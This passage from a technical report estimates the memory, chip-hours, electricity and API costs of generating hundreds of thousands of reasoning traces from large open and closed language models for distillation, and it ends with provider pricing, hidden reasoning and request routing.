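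Some of the parameter counts in the table need qualification. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters in April 2026. The final version, released in August, adds a module that speeds up text generation, and NVIDIA (2026) counts 1.65 trillion parameters in that version. The figure for GLM-5.3 is the number of parameters in the published files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. Z.ai advertises 744 billion for this family of models, and its figure of 40 billion active parameters dates from the earlier GLM-5. Xiaomi has replaced MiMo-V2.5-Pro with V2.6-Pro, whose size may differ. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the model's release in October, and the table gives the same rounded total.

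The smallest model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single H100. In the mathematics experiment by Shmidman and colleagues, its short traces trained students about as well as R1's did. At least for mathematics, a distiller would not have needed the eight H200s that R1 requires.

Kimi K3 is too large for a node of eight H200s, and Moonshot AI trained it at 4 bits, so there is no easy way left to shrink it. It fits on a node of eight B300s, a newer Nvidia chip with 288 GB of memory, which gives the node 2,304 GB. In the podcast *Open models recap*, Florian Brand, who works on open models, tells Lambert that loading the weights alone takes about one such node, and they discuss how much this slows the model's adoption. The largest open models have about four times as many parameters as R1, but one up-to-date node can still hold any of them because models have moved to 4 bits and chips have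 more memory. Lambert and Brand expected no open model of five or ten trillion parameters in 2026.

Active parameters have grown more slowly than total parameters. V4 Pro has about two and a half times as many parameters as R1 but uses only a third more for each token. A distiller's memory needs are therefore growing faster than its compute needs.

Some newer designs have a smaller cache. V4 Pro merges the stored results of neighbouring tokens, in groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. With a history of one million tokens, its cache is a tenth the size of that of DeepSeek V3.2, an earlier model with as many parameters as R1. If V3.2 needs about 70 GB for such a history, as R1's k would imply, V4 Pro needs about 7 GB. This lets one node hold many more agent sessions, but it matters little for short mathematics problems, where the cache was never the main use of memory.

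### Machines that can barely hold the model

A distiller can also hold a large model in memory without any AI chips. The H200 server in dstack's test had 2,048 GB of ordinary memory alongside its chips, enough for every model in the table at 4 bits. SGLang's developers list an Intel server processor among the hardware that can run R1 at 8 bits. Apple has sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with 512 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics chip, enough for R1 or GLM-5.3 at 4 bits.

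Another arrangement uses one graphics chip and a large amount of ordinary memory. The chip holds the cache and the small part of the model that every token uses (about 14 GB for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits), while the experts stay in ordinary memory. KTransformers, one of the programs that can run GLM-5.2, splits the work this way. It reads prompts faster as a result, but writing each token still requires fetching experts from the slower memory.

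The speed of that memory sets a ceiling on how fast the machine can write. At 4 bits, R1's active parameters amount to about 18.5 GB, and the machine has to read them for every token:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the active parameters

The ordinary memory in dstack's H200 server can deliver at most about 717 GB per second, which limits it to 39 tokens per second. The Mac Studio's memory is rated at 819 GB per second, which limits it to 44 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because a machine never reaches its rated memory speed and also has to do the arithmetic.

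For a single request, this server is not as far behind a GPU node as it sounds. Dominguez, in *Deploy DeepSeek-R1 671B on 8x NVIDIA H200 with SGLang*, measured about 48 tokens per second for one request on eight H200s. Dominguez's employer rents out such machines and had no reason to understate their speed. The node's memory is more than fifty times as fast as the server's ordinary memory, but one request uses very little of that bandwidth. The node's advantage appears only when it serves hundreds of requests together.

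Ordinary memory gains much less from running requests together. Eight requests at once would use about 22% of a layer's experts, compared with 25% if no two requests shared any, so the machine has to read almost eight times as much to write eight tokens as it would for one. Sharing becomes worthwhile at around 100 requests, when each step reads nearly the whole model. For R1 at 4 bits, the ceiling would then be about 210 tokens per second. The reference job would take more than five months at that speed, and ordinary processors would probably run out of computing power before reaching it. At the single-request ceiling of 39 tokens per second, the job would take more than two years. These machines are useful for trying out a teacher and checking a few hundred traces, but they are too slow to produce 300,000.

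Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3SR AI chip carries more memory inside the chip, so a group of these chips can hold an entire model there. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that Ergo generates about 400 tokens per second on Amazon's standard service and about 2,200 with the new chips. Customers pay for fast answers, but a distiller cares only about the total number of tokens and can use slower, cheaper memory.

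### How good open models are as teachers

The best open model has trailed the best closed one by about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That figure is based on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla also estimated the lag from data by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and found it was 4.4 months. This means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one.

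Other estimates are in the same range. Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months in its autumn 2026 report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest. Brand distrusts any single figure because people who want to show that a new open model is at the frontier pick benchmarks that support this, and others respond with ones that put it a year behind.

Moonshot AI's own results are closer still for its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 70.0% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, against 67.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7% against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. Companies tend to choose tests that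 favour their models, so these figures are weaker evidence than Epoch's index.

The evidence that students simply inherit their teachers' ability is poor. If they did, a four-month lag would matter very little to a distiller. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, produced a weak student. Lambert says the best open dataset of reasoning traces still comes from QwQ-32B, a model he calls ancient. Many people, including him, have tried and failed to improve on it by collecting traces from much stronger models.

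QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters and takes 64 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on one H100 without compression. If Lambert is right, the best-tested teacher for general reasoning needs less hardware than most models in the table.

Nobody has a settled explanation. Lambert guesses that the students had already learned from data resembling the output of Qwen, the model family that includes QwQ. Traces in a different style would then fit badly with what the student already knew, and the developer would have to redo an earlier stage of training to benefit from them. He says he doesn't know whether reasoning traces from Claude or Gemini would make his own laboratory's open model, Olmo, any smarter.

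Brand thinks the public may never find out how much a stronger teacher adds, because a company that published the comparison would have to reveal how it obtained the closed model's reasoning. He and Lambert also point out that if distillation alone were enough to catch up, anyone could reach the level of GLM or Kimi K3 by training on their output, but so far nobody has.

These findings concern how a teacher's traces affect a student that has already been broadly trained. They don't show that a weak teacher can teach a subject it hasn't mastered. A teacher that solves 5% of the problems in a set provides correct traces for only that 5%, and those are the easiest problems. A stronger teacher therefore matters more as the prompts get harder.

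Open teachers can also show their reasoning. Kimi K3 always returns its reasoning with the answer, whereas closed models usually hide theirs. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the permissive MIT licence, but some other open models have restrictions. Amazon restricts the resale of Ergo by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, and companies above the same threshold need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI to offer K3.1 Pro to others as a service. Neither restriction would stop a distiller from running the model privately.

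### What closed models still offer

Closed models have their clearest advantage in subjects where open ones do badly. On CritPt, a research-physics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 23.4% in Moonshot AI's own comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 20.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, K3 scored 93.5% and Sol 94.1%. A distiller therefore gains almost nothing from a closed teacher on questions like GPQA's. In research physics, Sol would produce over a third more correct traces than K3 from the same prompts, including some for problems that K3 could not solve at all.

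Cybersecurity is another such subject, because Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The released model solved 81% of the problems on one test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The company says the released model is weaker in this field than the strongest closed models.

Smaller differences appear in everyday work. Brand uses both kinds of model for programming and finds Kimi K3's code simpler and more readable, but OpenAI's Codex then catches unusual cases that K3 missed. A student trained only on K3's sessions might learn to miss the same kinds of cases.

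Outsiders can't always get the full benefit of a closed model, though, because developers may decline some requests or pass them to a less capable model. When Moonshot AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of very long programming tasks, this happened on 35% of the tasks. A distiller paying for those sessions would have received some of the output from a weaker teacher. Brand also expects developers to further restrict access to their most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biology, while models just below that level become cheap and widely available.

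Lambert thinks closed models help most in a new subject, but even there, a developer who has collected their answers still has to generate and filter more data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. A closed model may therefore generate only a small part of the dataset, with the rest generated on the developer's own machines.

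## Chip-hours, time and money for hundreds of thousands of traces

Once a machine can hold the teacher, its throughput determines how long the job takes:

chip-hours = output tokens ÷ (output tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

The reference job has 3 billion output tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, it needs about 830 chip-hours, or just over four days on an eight-chip node. Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 range from under 70 tokens per second per chip to more than 6,000, so the same job could take anywhere from about 130 to 12,000 chip-hours. Newer chips explain only part of this range. Two groups using H100s measured rates about forty times apart because they ran different numbers of requests at once and used different software. Some published rates also include prompt tokens.

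### What sets a machine's speed

Batching has the largest effect. In NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM*, a node of eight B200s generated 274 tokens per second for a single request and 35,612 for 3,072 requests at once. At the larger batch size, each request received fewer than 12 tokens per second, so a trace of 10,000 tokens would take about 14 minutes. That is too slow for a chat service but acceptable for distillation, where nobody is waiting for the answer and there are always more prompts to fill the batch.

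The gain comes from reading the weights once per step for the whole batch. A few hundred requests together need nearly every expert, and each request also needs its own cache, so

data read per step ≈ W + R × L × k

Here W is the size of the weights, and R, L and k are the requests, tokens per request and cache per token from the memory formula. R1 at 8 bits has 671 GB of weights, and 1,024 requests averaging 2,000 tokens add about 140 GB of cache. Eight H200s can read 38.4 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, so reading takes about 21 milliseconds per step. A single request reads only the 37 GB of active parameters, which takes about 1 millisecond, so the batch produces about a thousand times as many tokens per step for about twenty times the reading.

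In NVIDIA's test with 1,024 requests on eight H200s, each step took about 88 milliseconds, four times as long as the reading alone. Arithmetic, traffic between chips and the prompts of new requests account for the rest. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found signs of the same limit in a technique that guesses several tokens ahead. Guessing uses spare arithmetic capacity, so it speeds up small batches but tends to slow down large ones, which leave none.

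#### Spreading the experts

When eight H200s in a node share R1, each chip holds about 84 GB of weights and, with a large batch, reads nearly all of them at every step. If 72 chips share the model, each holds about 9 GB, which leaves more memory capacity and bandwidth for requests. Engineers call this wide expert parallelism.

Spreading the experts across chips requires more communication, because in almost every layer each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), a report by Huawei's xDeepServe team, found that these exchanges took at least a quarter of the time spent on the expert layers. vLLM, a program for running large models, offsets part of the delay by splitting each batch in two and computing one half while the other half's data travels.

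A run can also slow down when some experts receive many more tokens than others. If a dataset covers only mathematics, its tokens may keep going to the same experts, and the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips wait. vLLM can count the tokens that go to each expert and rearrange the experts during the run.

#### Separating prefill from decode

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory, so a machine that handles both isn't ideal for either. A long prompt can also delay every other request in the batch. Large services therefore process prompts on one group of machines and send the resulting cache to another group, which generates the answers.

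The benefit of separate prefill machines depends on prompt length. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the team that develops SGLang, reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node on twelve nodes of H100s. At those rates, processing the prompt takes more than three quarters of the machine time for a chat request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, but less than 1% for a 200-token mathematics problem with a 10,000-token answer. Separate prefill machines would add little for the reference job.

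### One node against a cluster

A single node usually generates fewer tokens per chip than a cluster. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) reports that each node generates more tokens as more nodes share the experts. A node on its own holds more weights per chip, has less room for cache and usually has to mix prefill with decode.

The penalty varies. NVIDIA measured 1,436 output tokens per second per H200 on one node, about two thirds of the 2,200 that vLLM reports on a cluster. But before vLLM's developers improved the software, their cluster reached only about 1,500, close to NVIDIA's single node. The penalty can be much larger for a bigger model. On the day DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Shan and colleagues got up to five times better results from GB200s, which NVIDIA links in racks of 72, than from B200s. They attribute the lasting advantage of racks to the fast links,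 which let all 72 chips share the experts without using the slower network between nodes.

A distiller with only one node can recover some of the lost throughput by running larger batches and accepting slower answers. The remaining loss makes the job take longer but does not prevent it.

### Speeds measured on DeepSeek-R1

The slowest result comes from a real distillation project, Open R1, for which Hugging Face generated traces on 512 H100s in February 2025. With vLLM it made 15 traces per H100-hour, or about 180,000 a day across the cluster. After it switched to SGLang, it made 25 per H100-hour, or about 300,000 a day. At those rates the 800,000 traces would have taken between 32,000 and 53,000 H100-hours. Even if the traces averaged 10,000 tokens, 25 an hour is only 69 tokens per second per chip.

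Software explains much of this. When every layer is divided among the chips, each chip keeps its own copy of R1's compact cache, according to vLLM, and an H200 has only 34 GB left for it after loading the weights. dstack's test on eight H200s slowed down sharply with vLLM, and under this layout 128 requests in that test would have needed about 86 GB of cache on every chip. Later versions of vLLM store each request's cache on one chip, so the node can hold many more requests. The duplicated cache may also be why Hugging Face needed four nodes instead of two.

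DeepSeek spent 5,000 H800-hours producing R1's fine-tuning data. The finished dataset has 4.3 billion tokens, which works out to about 240 finished tokens per second per chip. If the filter removed half of the teacher's output, the teacher generated about 480 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's hours may also cover other work, such as checking answers with a second model. At these two rates, the reference job would take about 1,700 to 3,500 H800-hours.

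Services with many users produce more tokens per chip. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), a collection of the company's published software and performance data, gives 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second per H800 node, or 1,850 output tokens per chip. *DeepSeek Enhances AI Inference Efficiency and Cost Optimization* gives 168 billion output tokens in one day from an average of about 227 nodes, or about 1,070 per second per chip across the whole service. This lower figure presumably includes the nodes that were reading prompts.

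LMSYS measured 22,300 output tokens per second per node with prompts of 2,000 tokens. That is about 2,790 per H100, or forty times the Open R1 rate on the same kind of chip. The vLLM figure of 2,200 tokens per second per H200 comes from a cluster run by CoreWeave, a cloud company. vLLM doesn't state whether this figure includes input tokens, although it reports prefill and decode results separately.

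In July 2026 the industry group MLCommons published the first results of MLPerf Endpoints, a test of online services under load. CoreWeave ran R1 on 68 GB200 chips and generated 441,740 output tokens per second for 16,384 simultaneous requests. MLCommons verified that total, but CoreWeave marks the per-chip figure of 6,496 as unverified because it got it by dividing the total by the number of chips. CoreWeave rents out such machines, so it has a reason to publish its best result.

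#### Chips other than Nvidia's best

Huawei's Ascend chips reach similar speeds to the H200. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports running R1 at 8 bits on a system of 384 linked chips. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while every request received at least 20. When each request had to receive more than 66 tokens per second, the rate per chip fell to 538. A later system from Huawei's cloud business reached a peak of 2,400 per chip. Both papers come from Huawei, which sells the hardware, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

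The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, generates tokens faster than its arithmetic speed would imply. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) puts its 16-bit speed at 148 trillion operations per second, about 15% of the H800's 989 trillion. But a node of H20s generated 5,700 output tokens per second, or about 710 per chip, which is nearly 40% of the H800's rate in DeepSeek's service. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, compared with the H800's 80 GB.

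The table converts each rate into chip-hours for the reference job.

| Chip | Measured by | Machines | Output tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours for the reference job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hugging Face | 4 nodes | Up to 69 | 12,000 or more |
| H20 | LMSYS | Several nodes | 710 | 1,170 |
| H200 | NVIDIA | 1 node | 1,436 | 580 |
| H800 | DeepSeek | Many nodes | 1,850 | 450 |
| Ascend 910 | Zuo and colleagues | One 384-chip system | 1,943 | 430 |
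| H200 | vLLM | Several nodes | 2,200 | 380 |
| H100 | LMSYS | 12 nodes | 2,790 | 300 |
| B200 | NVIDIA | 1 node | 4,451 | 190 |
| GB200 | CoreWeave | 17 nodes in one rack | 6,496 | 130 |

The tests used different prompt and answer lengths, so small differences between rows mean little. The B200 figure is for a 4-bit version of R1.

### Benchmarks that count the prompt

Published speeds may include input tokens. One source is InferenceX, a benchmark that the research company SemiAnalysis updates continuously. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second. The test uses 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, and SemiAnalysis prices the result per million total tokens. Only about a ninth of the 982, or 109 tokens per second, is output.

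Treating 982 tokens per second as the output rate gives 850 H200-hours, but that rate includes input tokens. Using 109 gives 7,600 H200-hours, but this assumes that the distiller's machine also spends most of its time processing input, and the reference job's prompts are very short. NVIDIA's single-node test is a better match because it used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, and it lists output separately. Counting the input as well would raise its H200 result from 11,489 tokens per second to 17,234.

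Throughput per chip also depends on the required speed per user. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200*, it falls from 6,799 total tokens per second per chip at 30 tokens per second per user to 4,610 at 50 and 1,598 at 200. The highest throughput in any configuration was 13,430. A distiller should look at the figures for low speeds per user.

The H100 does badly on this test. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 total tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user, although the H100 and H200 calculate at about the same speed. The H100 has less memory, so R1's weights leave less room for requests. SemiAnalysis also tried fewer configurations for it, 72 against 161 for the H200, and last tested it in February 2026. The gap is much smaller at peak throughput, where the H100 reached 1,376 total tokens per second per chip and the H200 reached 2,965.

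### The reference job in hours and dollars

At the faster Open R1 rate, 300,000 traces take 300,000 ÷ 25 = 12,000 H100-hours. Two H100 nodes, the fewest that can hold R1 at 8 bits, would take 750 hours, or 31 days, and four nodes would take 16 days. These figures assume that the Open R1 traces averaged 10,000 tokens, but the real average was between 4,000 and 10,000. If the average was 4,000, the reference job would need 30,000 H100-hours, and two nodes would take two and a half months.

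At the vLLM rate, 3 billion tokens take 3 billion ÷ 2,200 = 1.36 million chip-seconds, or about 380 H200-hours. That is two days on eight H200s, but a single node probably wouldn't match the cluster's rate. NVIDIA's single-node rate gives 580 H200-hours, or three days on the same eight chips, and is the better estimate for a distiller with one machine.

NVIDIA's test used shorter answers than the reference job, but this should not change the estimate much. Each 10,000-token trace takes up about 0.35 GB of cache on average while the teacher writes it, so 1,024 at once would need about 360 GB of the node's 450 GB of free memory. Reading that cache would lengthen each step by about 6 milliseconds out of 88. The software also needs working space, so a distiller might have to run somewhat fewer requests at once, but the shorter prompts would save time.

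SemiAnalysis lists each chip's hourly price for very large cloud companies, specialist AI clouds and retail customers. An H100 costs between $1.17 and $1.78 an hour, an H200 between $1.22 and $2.05, and a B200 between $1.73 and $2.60. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for its H800s, so its 5,000 hours came to $10,000. The table uses the retail prices, since a small distiller is unlikely to get lower ones.

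| Set-up for R1 | 100,000 traces | 300,000 traces | 1 million traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, Open R1 rate | 4,000 chip-hours, 10 days, $7,100 | 12,000 chip-hours, 31 days, $21,400 | 40,000 chip-hours, 104 days, $71,200 |
| 8 H200s, NVIDIA rate | 190 chip-hours, 1 day, $400 | 580 chip-hours, 3 days, $1,200 | 1,930 chip-hours, 10 days, $4,000 |
| 8 H200s, vLLM cluster rate | 130 chip-hours, 16 hours, $260 | 380 chip-hours, 2 days, $780 | 1,260 chip-hours, 7 days, $2,600 |
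| 8 B200s, NVIDIA rate | 60 chip-hours, 8 hours, $160 | 190 chip-hours, 1 day, $490 | 620 chip-hours, 3 days, $1,600 |

The table counts all the traces the teacher writes, so a distiller who expects to discard half would need to double the figures. The totals also leave out loading the model, trial runs, failed requests and the end of the job, when the last long traces run in a nearly empty batch. Even if these extras doubled the bill, the reference job would cost under $2,500 on a rented node of H200s.

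The first row differs from the others mostly because of software and settings, so a distiller's skill matters more than the choice of chip. Software also improves quickly. Shan and colleagues found that V4 Pro ran more than 100 times faster on AMD's MI355X chips 26 days after the model's release than on the first day, when each user received only one or two tokens per second. On the B200, the speed rose about 1.7 times in six weeks. Distilling from a brand-new model may therefore cost much more than distilling from it a month later.

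A larger teacher does not have to cost more. Shan and colleagues estimate that running V4 Pro on GB300 racks costs $0.156 per million output tokens, at 50 tokens per second per user. The reference job would cost about $470 at that price, although V4 Pro has about two and a half times as many parameters as R1. The estimate uses the owner's costs, not a rental price, and the fastest hardware in their comparison.

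#### Electricity

Shan and colleagues put power use at about 2.17 kilowatts per B200, including the rest of the server and the data centre's cooling. The reference job on eight B200s would therefore use about 400 kilowatt-hours. Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at 700 watts, and doubling that to cover everything else gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The job would then use about 800 kilowatt-hours at Nvidia's H200 rate and about 17,000 at the Open R1 rate.

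At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $40, $80 and $1,700 respectively. Rental prices already include it, and for someone who owns the chips, it is a small expense compared with the hardware.

### Operations performed and capacity used

At two operations per active parameter per token, the reference job takes 2 × 37 billion × 3 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Another method multiplies the chips' rated speed by the time they run. This may be easier for an outsider, who can observe chips and hours more readily than operations. For the Open R1 rate, it gives 12,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second, or 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 190 times the first figure.

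| Case | Capacity × time | Share that the 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP make up |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Open R1 rate | 4.3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| H200, NVIDIA single-node rate | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 11% |
| Ascend 910, rate from Zuo and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| H200, vLLM rate | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 16% |
| H20, LMSYS rate | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 36% |

The Nvidia rows use 16-bit speeds. R1 runs mostly at 8 bits, where the H100 and H20 can do twice as many operations per second, so using 8-bit speeds would halve their shares.

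Part of the gap comes from arithmetic units waiting for memory or for other chips. The Open R1 chips waited most because they served few requests at once. The H20 uses the highest share of its arithmetic capacity because that capacity is small.

No program reaches a chip's rated speed. The H800 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The routines DeepSeek wrote for this family of chips reach up to 580 trillion at 16 bits and 1,350 trillion at 8 bits.

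The short formula also ignores the prompts and the arithmetic of comparing each new token with the cached ones, which grows with the length of the trace. The chips therefore performed somewhat more than 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, but well under their capacity multiplied by time.

The choice of method changes the estimate by a factor of 3 to 190, but even the Open R1 figure is less than a twentieth of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest training limit among the proposals mentioned earlier.

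### When the teacher is an agent

Agent sessions use the hardware differently because the teacher processes so much input. One agent averaged 37,800 output tokens, 48,700 new input tokens and 2.60 million cached tokens per task. For 100,000 such sessions, the teacher would generate 3.8 billion tokens, about a quarter more than in the reference job. It would also process 4.9 billion new input tokens and reuse 260 billion from the cache.

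LMSYS's rates for H100s give a rough idea of the time. The estimate depends on how much of the history the machines can keep.

| Share of input tokens read from the cache | Input tokens to process | H100-hours | Rent at $1.78 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, everything that can be reused | 4.9 billion | 580 | $1,000 |
| 92% | 20 billion | 1,230 | $2,200 |
| None | 265 billion | 11,600 | $20,700 |

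Losing the cache makes the job twenty times as expensive. The middle row matches a case measured in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which replayed real programming sessions on V4 Pro. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. A node of B300s serving 384 sessions had 91% of the input cached in its chips' memory and another 1.4% in ordinary memory. A node of B200s serving 196 sessions had only 73% cached in chip memory and nearly 20% in ordinary memory.

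Chip memory determines these numbers, because a node with more memory can run more agent sessions at once. The B300 node had room for about 43 million tokens of history and the B200 node for about 22 million, or roughly 112,000 tokens per session on both. Quilici and colleagues also found that the H200, which has even less memory, could serve V4 Pro only at low concurrency.

Tool calls complicate this further because, while a tool runs, the server must either keep the session's cache, which leaves less memory for other sessions, or discard it and recompute it from the session's history. Applied Compute, a company that trains agents, found that most tool calls in its runs took about a second, but some took more than 100 seconds.

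The table's hours are probably too low. LMSYS measured its rates with prompts of 2,000 tokens, and decode is slower when each step reads a history fifty times as long. AA-AgentPerf is a better check because it measures how many programming agents a machine can serve at a required speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average of about 27,000 input tokens per request.

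Vaughan (2026), in the personal blog post *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, reports that each GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at 20 tokens per second each on V4 Pro. At that rate, about 1,150 output tokens per second per chip, 100,000 sessions would take about 910 GB300-hours. A single node of B300s served about a third as many agents per megawatt as the GB300 rack. If the two chips draw similar power, the single node would need about 2,700 chip-hours, or two weeks, for the same sessions. This would cost about $7,000 at the B200's retail rental price, but a B300 probably rents for more.

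The true time could be longer or shorter. The test allows up to 10 seconds before each answer begins, and a 250-token turn takes only about 12 seconds to write, so waiting could add up to 80% to the time. But a distiller doesn't need 20 tokens per second in each session and could run more sessions at once until the cache filled the memory.

Shorter sessions take far fewer chip-hours. Applied Compute's typical run had about 20 tool turns, with replies of 200 to 300 tokens, tool results of about 500 and an opening prompt of about 10,000. That comes to about 5,000 output tokens and 20,000 new input tokens per session. At LMSYS's rates and with the whole history cached, 100,000 such sessions would take about 135 H100-hours, with more of that time spent processing input than generating output.

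## Buying traces through a commercial API, and how providers notice

A distiller who buys traces through a commercial API needs no AI chips to run the teacher, because the provider runs it. An ordinary computer can send the prompts and store the answers. At about four bytes of text per token, the 3 billion output tokens of the reference job take up 12 GB. The distiller still needs ordinary processors to check the answers, and AI chips later to train the student.

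The job is small for a large provider too. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion output tokens in one day in early 2025, so the reference job would have used about 26 minutes of its output. A provider of that size would not notice the job from the load on its machines, so it has to look at who sends the requests and what they ask for.

### What the reference job costs

Providers charge separately for what the customer sends and what the model writes:

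cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

At $20 per million output tokens, 3 billion tokens cost $60,000. Mathematics prompts of 200 tokens each would add 60 million input tokens, which cost less than $500 at any of the prices below.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the launch post for the company's strongest generally available model, lists output at $40 per million tokens and input at $8, down from $50 and $10 for the previous version. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model from July. Finout, another vendor, gives $30 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced as its flagship. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, an open model, on its own service in early 2025.

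| Model | Price per million output tokens | Reference job | Reference job at the batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $75,000 | $37,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1, early 2025 | $2.19 | $6,600 | – |

Anthropic charges a batch price, 50% off both input and output, when a customer submits a large volume of requests for processing later. Its rate card shows the same discount on newer models, and the figure for Fable 5.2 is based on the assumption that the discount applies there too. A distiller loses nothing by waiting, so the batch price is the realistic one for the reference job.

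At the full price of Fable 5.2, each 10,000-token trace costs $0.40. If 55% of the traces pass the filter, each usable one costs about $0.73, and at Open R1's pass rate of 27.5% it costs about $1.45. Trace length, which depends on the teacher, matters as much as the pass rate. The low variant of the reference job, with 3,500 tokens per trace, would cost $42,000, and the high variant, with 15,500, would cost $186,000.

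The open model is far cheaper because several companies can run the same weights and compete on price. An efficient operator would spend about $470 to run the reference job on DeepSeek V4 Pro, by the earlier estimate from Shan and colleagues. Hosts' markups vary. Even R1's 2025 price, about five times the cost of renting eight H200s for the job, could suit a small team that doesn't want to set up and run a node.

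#### Rate limits

Providers cap the requests and tokens a customer can use per minute, and they usually raise the caps as the customer spends more. Spread over 30 days, the reference job needs about 69,000 output tokens and seven requests per minute. A customer capped at 20,000 output tokens per minute would need 104 days. Without a cap, the job would take a week if 100 requests ran at once and each produced 50 tokens per second.

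#### Agent sessions

Agents cost more because the customer pays each time the model reads the session's history, though cached text is charged at a lower rate. A cached token costs $0.20 per million on Fable 5.2, one fortieth of the normal input price, and $0.50 per million on Opus 5, one tenth of the normal price. The table shows the cost of 100,000 sessions of the size used earlier, each with 37,800 output tokens, 48,700 new input tokens and 2.60 million cached tokens. It assumes that storing new text in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, the standard rate in Anthropic's documentation.

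| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $151,000 | $95,000 |
| New input | $49,000 | $30,000 |
| Reading from the cache | $52,000 | $130,000 |
| Total | $252,000 | $255,000 |

The stronger model costs about the same as the weaker one because its cached text is cheaper. Without caching, the input alone would cost over $2 million on Fable 5.2. The batch discount is also harder to use because each turn depends on the result of the previous one, so a session of 60 turns would wait in the queue 60 times.

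### What the buyer does not get

R1 shows its full reasoning, but the leading closed models don't. Users of OpenAI's models normally see the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's use of tools, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). Claude also summarises its reasoning. Google's Gemini briefly showed its full reasoning, and Interconnects thinks Google probably stopped for fear of distillation.

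The buyer still pays for the hidden reasoning, since Anthropic bills it at the output price. If 9,000 of a trace's 10,000 tokens are hidden, the reference job on Fable 5.2 costs $120,000 and returns only 300 million tokens of visible answers, plus the summaries, which works out to $400 per million answer tokens.

OpenAI has tested how much access to a teacher's reasoning matters. It trained two copies of the same student on the teacher's programming and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with only what a normal user would see. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training with reinforcement learning, that copy stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other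 did better at smaller ones. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. The experiment only partly supports this, and it suggests that a distiller can learn a good deal from the visible output alone. This is especially likely when the teacher works as an agent, because the commands it runs and the files it edits are visible.

The buyer may also not get the model they asked for. According to Finout, when Fable 5's classifiers (small models that sort requests) flag a request as distillation, cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, charges the lower price and tells the user. In early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions across all three categories.

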